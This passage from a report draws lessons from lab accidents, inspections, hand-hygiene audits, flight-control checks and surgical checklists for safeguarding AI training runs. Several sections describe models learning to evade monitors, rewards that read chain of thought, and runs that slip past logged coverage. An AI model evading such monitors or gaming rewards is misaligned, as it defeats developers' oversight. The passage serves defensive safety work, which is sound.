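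The live spores were few and in liquid, which made them hard to inhale, and no one is known to have fallen ill. Hassell's *Opening Statement* (2015) reports that 31 people began preventive treatment.

Investigators disagreed about how much the staff were at fault. According to Inside Defense, the department's first review, in July 2015, found that they appeared to have followed their protocols correctly but that the protocols were deficient. The review also cited a shortage of research on killing spores, although Ernest Blatchley, an environmental engineer at Purdue University, told BuzzFeed News that such research was "quite extensive". In December the Army's investigation described a culture of complacency going back to at least 2008. It found that some staff had manipulated or carelessly produced death certificates, and it named 12 people the Army should consider holding accountable. But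 it could not show that any one failure had caused the shipments, or that better conduct would have prevented them.

The Defense Department stopped producing and shipping dead anthrax while researchers worked on standard methods for killing and testing the bacteria. CDC suspended Dugway's permission to handle dangerous pathogens after the Army's investigators found contamination outside the protected area of a laboratory. The department also put the Army in charge of biosafety across its laboratories, which had reported to four chains of command. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) reports that the department had made progress on the investigation's 35 recommendations by 2018.

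### Expired disinfectant in Lanzhou

Zhongmu Lanzhou, a vaccine factory in the Chinese city of Lanzhou, also failed to kill bacteria before releasing them. It made livestock vaccines from live, weakened brucella. These bacteria cause brucellosis, an illness with fever and joint pain that can become chronic. The factory relied on disinfectant to kill bacteria in the waste gas from its fermentation tanks. In July and August 2019 it used expired disinfectant, and contaminated gas drifted downwind to a veterinary research institute, according to *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis*.

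Checking the date on a container is a very simple precaution, but here one lapse affected the treatment of waste gas for weeks. That makes it a common-cause failure, like the faulty template that spoils 500 training runs.

The leak came to light on 28 November, about three months after it ended, when two students at the institute tested positive for antibodies to brucella. By 25 December the institute had screened 671 students and staff and found antibodies in 181, only one of whom had symptoms. Eleven months later, 10,528 people living nearby had tested positive. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* calls this the largest and longest outbreak of laboratory origin on record. Antibodies show exposure but not necessarily illness, so the number of people harmed is much less certain. The authorities withdrew the plant's licence to make brucellosis vaccines, and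 3,244 people signed compensation agreements.

Brucella has also infected workers at other vaccine plants. *What risk do Brucella vaccines pose to humans?* describes an outbreak in Gerona, Spain, reported in 1987, in which poor disinfection and a ventilation fault led to 28 acute infections among 164 workers. In December 2020, a year after the discovery in Lanzhou, brucella infected workers at another Chinese vaccine company, in Chongqing. Staff there had been opening and preparing the bacteria without protective covers, according to *Outbreak of occupational Brucella infection caused by live attenuated Brucella vaccine*.

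### What the cases leave out

None of these histories gives the rate at which a precaution fails, because nobody counted the times it worked. The Singapore institute may have handled hundreds of vials without mixing two viruses, or it may have mixed them often and been lucky. Dugway is a partial exception, because it had kept 33 of its batches and could retest them. Even there, the 53 batches no longer in stock may have been better or worse than those 33.

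National surveillance helps only a little in estimating how often a glove tears or a treatment fails. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports 3.8 exposure incidents per 100 active licences, but a licence may cover anything from a few procedures a week to thousands.

The counts of failures are also too low. US rules required laboratories to report releases of the most dangerous pathogens, but the reporting form had no question about whether incomplete inactivation was the cause. The responsible programme knew of 10 such incidents between 2003 and 2015. GAO found 11 more and considered the true total unknown. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* examined earlier lists of laboratory accidents and found that none was complete, partly because published accounts depend on people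 reporting their own mistakes.

Most reported failures do no visible harm, so case histories of famous outbreaks are unrepresentative. US laboratories filed 639 reports of releases from 2004 to 2010, and only 11 involved infections, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. None of those infections was fatal or spread to another person.

Dekker's objection about hindsight applies to these histories too. The Singapore panel's findings allow a small check on hindsight, because the panel also visited laboratories that had not infected the student. It found staff at Singapore General Hospital doing level 2 and level 3 work in the same space, with different kinds of mask. It found crowded rooms and a weak safety culture at the National University of Singapore, and wanted the virology laboratory there to pass a new audit before reopening.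 Only the Defence Science Organisation had no significant problems. Poor habits were therefore more widespread than infections, so a missing logbook at the Environmental Health Institute explains less about the infection than it first seems to.

The cases are better evidence of how a failure stays hidden. At Dugway, the positive tests, the 2007 complaint and the untested doses all existed before anyone knew the outcome. An investigator did not need hindsight to see that staff were sending failed batches back for more radiation year after year. The cases can also show that a failure is possible. One certified batch of live anthrax disproves the belief that certified batches are always dead, however many good batches went uncounted.

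### How far the comparison with training runs holds

In Singapore and Beijing, the failure of a precaution came to light because people got sick. A spoiled training run may show no sign of the failure. If a reward function has access to the chain of thought, the model may score well and its reasoning may contain fewer troubling passages than before, so the run could look better than a sound one.

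Illness reveals a safety failure less reliably than the SARS cases suggest. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from Dugway's anthrax in 12 years, and all but one of the first 181 people with antibodies in Lanzhou felt well. In both places, people found the problem only by testing. AI training is closer to these two cases than to the SARS cases, because developers also have to look for failures.

Checks are much easier to do in software. The Army's investigators pointed out that Dugway would have had to test an entire batch to prove it contained no live spores, which would have left nothing to ship. A program can read the settings of all 5,000 training runs a laboratory does in a year without altering any of them. It can also compare today's settings with last month's, whereas a scientist who cuts a treatment short at the bench may leave no trace. A developer therefore has less excuse than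 Dugway for checking only a 5 per cent sample of whatever a program can read.

Checking every setting can still miss faults in a run. The settings may specify that the grader receives only the final answer, while code elsewhere attaches the reasoning to it, so a check has to examine what actually reaches the grader. Some safeguards are also more like laboratory bench work than reading a file, because reviews of environments and monitors miss some faults even when they cover every run.

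Models also differ from microbes because they can learn to evade a test. A spore may recover after irradiation, but it does not learn what the laboratory looks for. If developers penalise the attempts that a monitor flags, training favours those it misses, including successful cheating. The monitor can then become less useful even if staff switch it on for every run. The biosafety cases include nothing similar, so they offer no guidance on how often developers should replace or retest their monitors.

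The results of a spoiled training run may also be harder to recall than the spores were. Of the 192 laboratories that Hassell listed in July 2015, 106 had received their spores from another recipient rather than directly from Dugway. Investigators could trace those vials, and the laboratories could destroy them. A developer has no such remedy once it has built later models on a spoiled run, and retraining them could be expensive.

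Dugway's most useful lesson for AI developers may be that safety checks themselves need testing. A biological laboratory can add a known number of live spores to a dead batch and count how often its method detects them. Similarly, an AI developer can launch a small, disposable run in which the grader is deliberately given access to the chain of thought, and see whether the automated check reports it.

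## Inspections and measured compliance in routine work

A compliance rate is the number of times people carried out a precaution divided by the number of times they should have. Histories of laboratory-acquired infections contain neither number. Inspections come closer to providing these counts because they cover laboratories that have had no accident. Sensors in hospitals and aircraft come closer still because they record the same small precaution hundreds or even millions of times, whether or not anything goes wrong.

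### How US inspectors check laboratories

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates American laboratories that hold select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. Anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus are on the list. CDC runs the programme jointly with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture. Inspectors visit an organisation before it can register and again at each renewal, usually every three years. Between renewals they make at least one verification visit, which focuses on the work where violations are most likely.

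A 2017 GAO audit of the programme described these visits. Inspectors work through checklists based on the regulations and on national biosafety guidelines. They read safety plans, inventories and training records, walk through the laboratory and interview staff. One or two inspectors can cover a simple laboratory in a day, while a complex one may take ten inspectors a couple of weeks. Since February 2017, the programme's policy has been to make every verification visit unannounced.

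According to the latest annual report, 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people had permission to handle select agents at the end of 2024. The programme carried out 196 inspections that year. It suspended or revoked no registrations, but referred one organisation for possible fines over its inventory and records. Two organisations were working through corrective action plans.

Newer figures cover only the inspection paperwork. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports, 88 per cent of them within its target of 30 business days. Nearly all the late reports followed a lapse in government funding that autumn. Seven of the 164 reports covered inspections from 2024, and 12 more reports were still pending at the end of 2025, which suggests about 169 inspections that year. Inspectors made two findings serious enough to need immediate action.

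The programme concludes that most registered organisations comply, citing the "small number of compliance issues" in its 2024 report. Those figures are weak evidence because a suspension happens only if an inspector notices a violation and a manager judges it serious enough. A low count could also result from mild enforcement. CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, an internal review from 2015, found that the agency's enforcement options were limited and hard to match to the range of problems inspectors find. It recommended a trial of scoring each finding by severity. The programme's strongest penalties are heavy and rare, unlike the light, frequent ones that Erev and colleagues tested.

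### What laboratories report between visits

Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release of a select agent. A release includes any exposure of a worker and any escape beyond the primary barriers, so even a minor needle injury can count. In October 2024, for example, a worker in a level 3 laboratory in Galveston, Texas, was pricked by a clean needle when about to draw blood from a rabbit infected with anthrax. The worker took antibiotics, although a laboratory official called the risk "extremely tiny", according to Houston Landing's *Galveston biolabs disclose mishaps that potentially exposed workers to infectious diseases*.

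The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases in 2024. It agreed with the laboratories that 42 of the releases posed little or no risk of exposure. The other 231 involved exposure at work. Laboratories gave 945 people medical checks or treatment, and nobody fell ill.

Unregistered laboratories, many of them clinical, sent 190 of the 273 reports and accounted for 876 of the 945 people. Staff at such a laboratory may process a patient's sample on an open bench, following every rule for an ordinary sample, and discover only later that it contained a select agent. Precautions matched to the level of danger help little when nobody has recognised the danger. An AI developer could have the same problem with a run that looks like a minor experiment.

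Laboratories also reported nine losses. One laboratory later recovered its missing material, and the other eight cases were record-keeping errors, such as staff using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory.

The number of reported releases is hard to interpret. It could rise because laboratories have more accidents or because they report more of them. It also omits any failure that nobody noticed, as happened at Dugway.

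### The inspectors' own lapses

CDC and APHIS both own laboratories that the programme inspects. To reduce this conflict of interest, the two agencies agreed in 2012 that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories. In March 2015 they also agreed that CDC would lead inspections of all laboratories owned by the Department of Agriculture. But APHIS led at least three inspections of those laboratories that year, the first in May. Officials told GAO that they had overlooked the new rule, and the programme had no process for catching the mistake.

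The inspectors had let one of their own recurring precautions lapse within about two months of adopting it. The rule was easy to follow, and no accident would have revealed the breach. According to GAO, the remedy was a written procedure in December 2017 and a check on who will lead each inspection before the schedule becomes final.

Many of the experts and laboratory staff GAO consulted also objected to the hours inspectors spend counting vials. A thief could take a trace of a pathogen from a vial and grow more without changing the count. Some laboratories complained that inspectors checked whether nicknames such as "Rob" matched registered names such as "Robert". Laboratories had reported no thefts since 2003, but several had accidentally released pathogens.

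Some experts thought that inspectors had paid too little attention to whether laboratory procedures worked, and that this may have contributed to the releases of 2014 and 2015. The programme replied that laboratories are responsible for verifying their own procedures. APHIS officials said that an inspector can easily see whether a door has a lock but has much more trouble judging whether people carry out a procedure safely.

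By 2020 the programme was using two scores to decide which laboratories to inspect, one based on a laboratory's size and contents and the other on its past violations. GAO regards all 11 of its recommendations as implemented. The scores should direct inspectors to riskier laboratories, but they do not help inspectors spot unsafe technique once they arrive.

Several federal agencies have inspected their own laboratories without making full use of the results. In 2016 GAO found that 13 of 14 agencies with high-containment laboratories inspected them routinely. Five of those agencies did not analyse trends in the results, and senior officials at eight agencies did not routinely receive them. A slow decline in compliance could have continued through years of inspections without anyone who had the authority to stop it finding out.

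### What a visit can reveal

Inspectors are good at checking things that are still there when they visit. They can test a door, measure the airflow, read a training record or compare a freezer's contents with the inventory. They can also ask a technician to demonstrate a procedure, which shows whether the technician knows how to do it. But these checks don't show how the technician did the procedure on an earlier day, unless that work left evidence.

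Laboratories can also prepare for inspections they expect. The programme's information system schedules inspections and shows laboratories in advance the items inspectors will assess. Advance notice is sensible if the purpose is to get faults repaired, because a laboratory that fixes its alarm the week before a visit still ends up with a working alarm. It is less helpful for habits, which can improve for the visit and then lapse. An unannounced visit prevents tidying beforehand, but staff still know the inspector is watching once the visit begins.

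In a laboratory that inactivates 20 samples a day on 250 days a year, an inspector who watches closely for five days sees 100 of the 5,000 treatments, or 2 per cent. If those 100 were typical, they would give a fair estimate of how often a common fault occurs, but a poor one for a rare fault. More visits would improve both estimates, but if people behave differently when watched, more visits will only give a more precise measurement of how they behave under inspection. Studies of hand cleaning in hospitals have measured how large the difference between watched and unwatched behaviour can be.

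### Hand cleaning with an auditor in sight

Nurses and doctors are supposed to clean their hands at defined points in a patient's care, such as before touching the patient. This takes seconds, and staff know the reason for it. Many hospitals send auditors to watch, and some publish the results. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, a recent expert review, describes trained observers as the "gold standard" because they can judge all five moments at which the standard guidelines require clean hands. But observers usually watch for short periods on weekdays and see at most a few per cent of the occasions when staff should clean their hands.

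Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, tested for the Hawthorne effect, in which staff behave differently when auditors are present. For eight months, an electronic system recorded every use of soap and alcohol rub in two units of a Toronto hospital and tracked where the auditors went. Dispensers within sight of an auditor were used 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 for dispensers out of sight at the same time. In the previous week, the dispensers that auditors later saw had been used 1.07 times an hour.

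To check whether auditors had arrived at busy times, the researchers looked at the few minutes before each arrival, when the rate was 1.50. That is somewhat higher than the previous week's figure, so timing may explain part of the difference, but most of the increase came after the auditor appeared. The rate inside patients' rooms did not change significantly. It should have fallen if staff had merely moved their usual hand cleaning into the corridor, where the auditor could see it.

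The Toronto system could not give a compliance rate because it counted uses but not the occasions that called for one. In a four-year study in an intensive care unit in São Paulo, sensors detected both, so compliance could be calculated. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, human observers recorded 64.7 per cent compliance over 484 occasions, while the sensors recorded 70.6 per cent over the same period. With no observer present, the sensors recorded 40.3 per cent over 26,421 occasions.

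This comparison is unusually clear because sensors measured compliance both with and without an observer. Human and electronic counts differed by about 6 percentage points, while compliance was about 30 points lower without an observer. However, the unobserved figure covers all 24 hours, so fatigue or thin staffing at night may explain some of the difference. The study also covered only two rooms.

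According to the 2024 task force behind the expert review, the size of the effect varies with the number of chances to observe, the usual level of compliance and how easy it is to comply. An easy precaution that people usually skip leaves the most room for a misleading improvement. AHRQ PSNet's *Out of sight, out of mind* (2020), a summary of another electronic study, reports that the effect lasted a limited time and varied with the auditor's location. IVTeam's *Duration of the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene events* adds that it was weaker in parts of the ward further from the auditor.

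Researchers sometimes hide the purpose of their visit to try to keep their presence from raising compliance. In the trial *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, observers used a cover story and stayed for no more than 15 minutes, because earlier work suggested that compliance starts to rise after about that long.

Electronic counts also have weaknesses. They miss nurses who comply by using a pocket bottle of alcohol rub, and they don't show whether somebody cleaned their hands before or after touching a patient. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, a study in an intensive care unit with Wi-Fi dispensers, had to base its expected number of uses on a standard patient, although real patients needed very different amounts of care. Still, ten observation periods over five weeks were enough to detect the observer effect. A hospital could run a similar test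 on its own audits before relying on them.

### Compliance falls during a shift

Auditors rarely stay long enough to see how compliance changes over a working day. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) tracked 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals over more than 13.7 million opportunities to clean their hands. They estimated that compliance fell by 8.7 percentage points from the start to the end of a typical 12-hour shift. AHRQ PSNet gives the simple averages as about 43 per cent in the first hour and 35 per cent in the last.

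Compliance fell more steeply during a shift when the work was more intense. It was higher after a longer break between shifts, especially among people whose compliance had been low at the end of their previous shift. People who had worked more hours in the preceding week had both a larger decline within a shift and a larger recovery after a break.

This pattern fits fatigue better than the slow processes that Vaughan and Snook describe. If staff had redefined the standard for themselves, a weekend off should not restore the original one. Rasmussen's account fits part of the result, since it implies that busy people will drop a step that takes effort. But the study did not randomly assign shifts or workloads, and tasks at the end of a shift may differ from those at the beginning in ways that affect hand cleaning.

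The low starting figure is more troubling than the decline. Staff complied only about 43 per cent of the time in their first hour at work, so a schedule that kept everybody that fresh would still leave compliance at about that level.

Automated safeguards on a training run depend on people who can get tired while reviewing new RL environments, reading the monitor's alerts and deciding whether a warning matters. A developer could compare reviewers' decisions from the start and end of the working day, or before and after a major deadline, to see whether they become less careful as they tire. If they do, shorter review sessions would be a better remedy than another reminder about the rules.

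### When monitoring begins, continues and stops

The same four researchers then studied the effects of monitoring each hospital caregiver electronically. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) used data from more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals over more than three years. The hospitals had installed the system in 71 units. Employees wore radio badges, and readers throughout the unit and at the dispensers picked up the signals, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment*.

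Hand-washing compliance rose after the hospitals started individual monitoring, then gradually declined while the monitoring continued. KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018) reports that after three years compliance had fallen back to the level of the first month. The researchers calculated that at that pace it would take ten years to lose the whole improvement. That estimate extrapolates far beyond a three-year trend, but it suggests that the monitoring had a lasting benefit even as its effect weakened.

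Some units later stopped monitoring individuals, though the dispensers kept counting. Staats and colleagues found that compliance in those units fell below its level before monitoring began. One explanation is that the badges had replaced the staff's own reasons for cleaning their hands, leaving little motivation once the badges were gone. Another is that managers in those units were losing interest in hand hygiene anyway, which would make ending the monitoring look more harmful than it was.

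The researchers warned that managers cannot "monitor and forget". Compliance fell from its peak even though the badges still recorded each person's behaviour. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers advise combining the technology with leadership and workplace norms. The study suggests that monitoring alone is not enough, but it did not test which addition would keep compliance high.

For an AI developer, this result applies mainly to steps that rely on people's effort, since a sandbox stays isolated however motivated the researchers are. A dashboard that shows which teams have skipped their environment reviews may stop influencing people once they learn that nobody follows up on it. Removing the dashboard to save money could leave the developer worse off than if it had never built one. It would be prudent at least to keep counting completed reviews for some months after the removal,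 as the hospitals did with their dispensers, to detect any fall.

### A flight-control check that pilots skipped for months

On 31 May 2014 a Gulfstream G-IV business jet failed to take off from Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts, and ran off the end of the runway. The two pilots, a flight attendant and four passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) that the pilots had not released the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked. They had also skipped a check before takeoff in which a pilot moves the controls as far as they will go in each direction. That check would have alerted them to the problem.

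The aircraft's recorder held data from earlier flights, so the investigators could tell whether this was an isolated mistake. According to the NTSB, the pilots had failed to make a complete check before 98 per cent of the previous 175 takeoffs. Flight Safety Australia's *Locked into error* counts three complete checks. AIN's *NTSB Docket on Bedford Accident Details Crew Actions* (2015) gave an earlier count of two in 176 flights.

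A check counted as complete only if the pilot moved the elevator, ailerons and rudder from stop to stop at any point between the recorder powering on and takeoff. The 98 per cent therefore includes checks in which the pilot moved the controls only part of the way, as well as checks that were skipped entirely.

A separate recorder captured cockpit voices, but only for the final flight. The pilots did not call for any of the five checklists due between starting the engines and lining up on the runway. The NTSB accepted that one of the pilots might have completed a checklist silently. The recording of the controls did not depend on what anyone said, and it also covered the earlier flights.

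AIN described the crew as experienced and certified under IS-BAO, a safety standard for business aviation, but these credentials gave no sign of the habit. An assessor in the cockpit would presumably have seen a complete check, because the crew, like staff during a hand-hygiene audit, would have known they were being watched.

The record also fits the theory that people learn from uneventful experience. Before the crash, the pilots had come to no harm in about 172 takeoffs without a complete check. If a crew leaves the gust lock on once in 1,000 takeoffs (an invented figure), it has about an 84 per cent chance of making 172 takeoffs without needing the check.

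These figures describe one aircraft and should not be generalized to all business pilots. The NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association to study compliance more widely. In response, the association published *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) and called for renewed emphasis on the checks.

### Documents, observers and sensors in a training system

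Evidence of compliance can come from a written record that somebody took a precaution (the Bedford crew's certificate), an observer who watched the work (the São Paulo auditors), or a sensor that recorded the event (the aircraft's data recorder). Compliance measured in these three ways can differ greatly for the same work. The table applies all three to the five safeguards on a training run.

| Safeguard | Documented | Observed | Recorded by a sensor |
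|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The settings file specifies a sandbox with no outside connection | A security engineer tests one sandbox with the researcher present | Network logs list every connection the run attempted |
| Monitoring | The launch form names the monitor | An auditor watches the monitor process some attempts | The monitor's log contains a result for each attempt |
| Environment review | A reviewer has signed the approval | A colleague sits in on a review | The review tool logs which files the reviewer opened and for how long |
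| Reward function cannot read the chain of thought | The settings specify that the grader receives only the final answer | An engineer goes through the grading code with its author | The system stores the exact text that reached the grader |
| Records | A policy requires the team to keep every attempt | An auditor asks the team for a few transcripts | A program compares the number of stored attempts with the number made |

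A settings file counts as a document even though a computer reads it, because other code can override it, just as a pilot can skip a check printed in the manual.

Documents are easier to collect and compare than evidence of compliance, which may be why large reviews tend to rely on them. In 2026 GAO compared the biosafety laws and guidelines of selected G20 members with ten components of the American system, but did not assess how well those members implemented or enforced them. Such a comparison can show which countries lack a rule on a subject, but not whether countries follow the rules they have. Similarly, a review of AI developers' published safety policies would not show whether the developers follow them.

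Measuring compliance with sensors still requires a reliable count of the occasions when the safeguard was needed. Suppose a developer launches 5,000 runs and the monitor works on 4,900 of them. The monitor's log will show complete coverage, because the other 100 runs never appear in it. To find the true figure, 98 per cent, the developer must compare that log with a separate list of runs, such as one from the system that assigns chips to jobs. Experiments on a researcher's own machine may be missing from both.

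Some safeguards are also hard to measure. A log can record that a reviewer had an environment open for 20 minutes, but not whether the reviewer thought about how a model might cheat. A human observer may still be the best judge of those steps, as with the five moments for hand hygiene. A developer can reduce the observer effect by choosing which reviews to examine after the reviewers have finished them. The audit needs a larger sample to find rarer lapses. A second reviewer can then check each selected environment without knowing the first reviewer's verdict.

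Someone also has to act on what the sensors record. The Gulfstream's recorder held evidence of the skipped checks long before the crash, yet the habit continued, so nobody had either looked at the data or acted on it. A developer could have a program compare the two lists of runs every day and report any mismatch to a named person with the authority to stop the run.

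## Trials of checklists

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched a 19-item checklist for surgical teams in 2008. The first study of it reported that deaths fell by almost half, and thousands of hospitals adopted it. Later studies of the list, and of a similar one for preventing infections in intensive care, found effects ranging from a large benefit to none. Some of the disagreement comes from study design, and the rest seems to come from how hospitals used the lists. How hospitals used them matters more to an AI developer considering a checklist for its training runs.

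### How a checklist is meant to work

A surgical team using the WHO list stops before the patient receives an anaesthetic, just before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. At each stop, team members confirm items aloud, such as the patient's identity, whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, and whether the sponge count is complete.

The checklist is partly a memory aid. *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* describes the checklist's goals as helping teams recall information they might otherwise forget and encouraging them to communicate. An experienced surgeon knows about antibiotics but can still forget them on a day full of interruptions. Pausing to go through the checklist also helps, because for a minute nobody has anything else to do.

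The checklist also gives junior staff permission to speak up. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the nurses report any concerns about sterility or equipment. This makes raising problems part of the nurse's job, so a nurse who notices one doesn't need the courage to interrupt a senior surgeon.

Somebody who fills in a checklist alone still gets the reminder, and perhaps a short pause, but has nobody to speak up.

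### A large fall in deaths at eight hospitals

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced the checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the change with 3,955 who had it afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share with a major complication from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

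In the study that made the checklist famous, the researchers also recorded six basic safety steps. Staff carried out all six for 34.2 per cent of patients before the checklist was introduced and 56.7 per cent afterwards, so more than four in ten patients still did not get every step.

The results from individual hospitals make it harder to say what the checklist did. At one hospital in a poorer country, complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent, mostly because fewer wounds became infected. Correct use of antibiotics there rose from 29.8 to 96.2 per cent, which is an obvious explanation. But at one hospital in a rich country, complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent even though staff carried out all six steps for about 94 per cent of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. The introductions and briefings may have helped, though the researchers could not measure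 how often those took place, or something other than the checklist may have been responsible.

A before-and-after study cannot establish whether the checklist caused the fall in complications, because anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. Haynes and colleagues argued that outcomes rarely improve so much in under a year without a cause. They also found that the presence of an observer in the operating room did not explain the fall. That finding addresses only part of the observer effect, because teams without an observer still knew that their hospital was testing a checklist.

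### Ontario's compulsory checklist

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. Nearly all introduced one within about two years, whether or not their surgeons were keen. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, covering the three months before and the three months after the checklist was introduced.

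After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths within 30 days or in hospital fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. The margin of error included a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not one close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues had reported.

The lower average risk of Ontario's patients, 61 per cent of whom went home the same day, does not explain the difference. Among patients who stayed in hospital, 1.71 per cent died before the checklist was introduced, close to the 1.5 per cent in the earlier study, and 1.58 per cent died after. The complication figures are weaker evidence than the death figures because they came from administrative records, which can omit complications but rarely omit deaths.

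Some of the people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected in Longwoods, a health policy publisher, that the study's method was unsound and that publishing it might harm patients. A more specific objection is that the hospitals may not really have used the list as often as they reported, which was in 92 per cent of operations in the spring of 2010 and at least 98 per cent after that. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reports that Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient safety researcher who wrote an editorial to accompany the study, doubted those figures. A coordinator, often a nurse in the operating room, usually decided whether a team had completed the list. The province did not require team training before hospitals began to report.

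### Ticking the list without performing it

Researchers who watch operations find much lower checklist compliance than hospitals report. In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012) observed surgical teams at a children's hospital and found that the teams covered only 4 of the checklist's 13 items in most operations. Levy and colleagues blamed this on how the hospital had introduced the checklist.

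Video allows a direct comparison with the official record. Surgical Safety Technologies, a company that sells a recording system for operating rooms, describes a study of 45 operations in 2021. The quality of checklist completion was 89 per cent according to the medical records, but 47 per cent according to reviewers who watched the video. All the teams made the first two stops, but only 80 per cent made the last one, after the operation. The sample was small, and the company profits from concern about such gaps.

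Periop Leader, a trade publication, summarises a study of 591 operations that measured separately whether teams covered each checklist item and whether they completed it purposefully. Teams covered about 96 per cent of items but completed only about 80 per cent with evident purpose. Operations with a delay, typically because equipment was missing or broken, scored lower on purposeful completion than those without one (77.1 against 80.5 per cent), but no lower on coverage. The difference is small, but it suggests that a count of ticks can miss the purposeful completion that makes a checklist effective.

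Poor use of the checklist could explain why the results from Ontario differ from those of the eight hospitals. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital that made the list compulsory and then found that teams fully completed it in only 39 per cent of operations. If the same were true in Ontario, and a fully completed list cut deaths by 47 per cent, as the original figures imply, deaths across the province would fall by 0.39 × 47, or about 18 per cent. That is just within the Ontario study's margin of error. The calculation uses the Dutch figure and assumes the original result is accurate, so it shows only that both studies could be right.

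The Dutch hospital's data also show how a simple comparison can misstate a checklist's effect. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, those whose teams completed it had about a quarter of the odds of dying, while those whose teams skipped it had odds more than 50 per cent higher. Teams probably skipped it when a patient was so ill that they had to hurry, so the illness, rather than the missing form, would explain the higher odds. An AI developer that compared training runs with and without a completed checklist could make the same mistake, because researchers would skip it most often on rushed or unusual runs.

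### A randomised trial in Norway

Urbach and colleagues complained that nobody had shown the checklist to work in a randomised trial. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported a randomised trial of it. Five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals began using the list one after another, three to four weeks apart and in random order, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. For three or four months, some specialties were using the list while others were not, which helped the researchers separate its effect from any general improvement.

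Complications fell from 19.9 per cent of 2,212 operations without the checklist to 11.5 per cent of 2,263 operations with it. The second figure excludes 820 operations after the checklist's introduction in which the team completed only part of the list or none of it. Including them raises the rate to 12.4 per cent, which is the fairer figure because a hospital that adopts a checklist will also have operations in which staff do not complete it.

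The two rates imply that about 15 per cent of the 820 operations had complications. Patients in these operations did worse than those who got the full checklist, as in the Netherlands, but better than patients before the checklist was introduced. Partial use may have helped them, since teams completed part of the checklist in 613 of the 820 operations. The mix of surgery had also changed, with orthopaedic operations rising from 33 to 55 per cent of the total. Orthopaedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients, though the share of heart and chest operations hardly changed.

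Haugen and colleagues adjusted for the type of surgery, the patient's health and the date, and the odds of a complication were still about twice as high without the checklist. However, the adjusted estimate leaves out the same 820 operations, and the trial randomised only five specialties, which makes it a small experiment however many patients they treated. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but that could have been due to chance. The trial is good evidence that the checklist can prevent complications, and weaker evidence of how many it prevents.

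Reviews have not produced a firmer estimate. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* covered 25 studies, with mixed results. In one of them, a US study of 6,935 patients, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent, while deaths and the overall rate of wound infections hardly changed. A study of 965 orthopaedic patients in Britain found small falls in deaths and complications that could have been due to chance.

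Urbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that combined the results of three before-and-after studies into one estimate, a 43 per cent reduction in deaths. Combining studies reduces the effect of chance, but if some of the improvement in all three would have happened without the checklist, the combined estimate will overstate the checklist's effect too. The more recent reviews face the same difficulty. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* included 13 studies published between 2009 and 2021, none of them randomised. *Safety of surgery*, which assessed the quality of meta-analyses, found only three on the WHO checklist that met its criteria in a literature search in May 2023.

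### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

A central venous catheter is a tube that ends in or near the heart, and bacteria that get in along it can cause a deadly bloodstream infection. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, studied a programme to prevent these infections in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. It promoted five precautions: washing hands, covering the patient and staff with sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, not inserting the catheter at the groin where possible, and removing catheters that were no longer needed.

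Researchers measure these infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months and was still zero after 18 months. Infections still occurred, at an average rate of 1.4 per 1,000 by the end of the study, and the median was zero partly because each unit used few catheters. A typical unit had about 450 catheter-days in three months. At the 1.4 rate, it would average 0.63 infections in that time and have about a 53 per cent chance of recording none. The statistical model's estimate of a 66 per cent fall is a better guide to the improvement.

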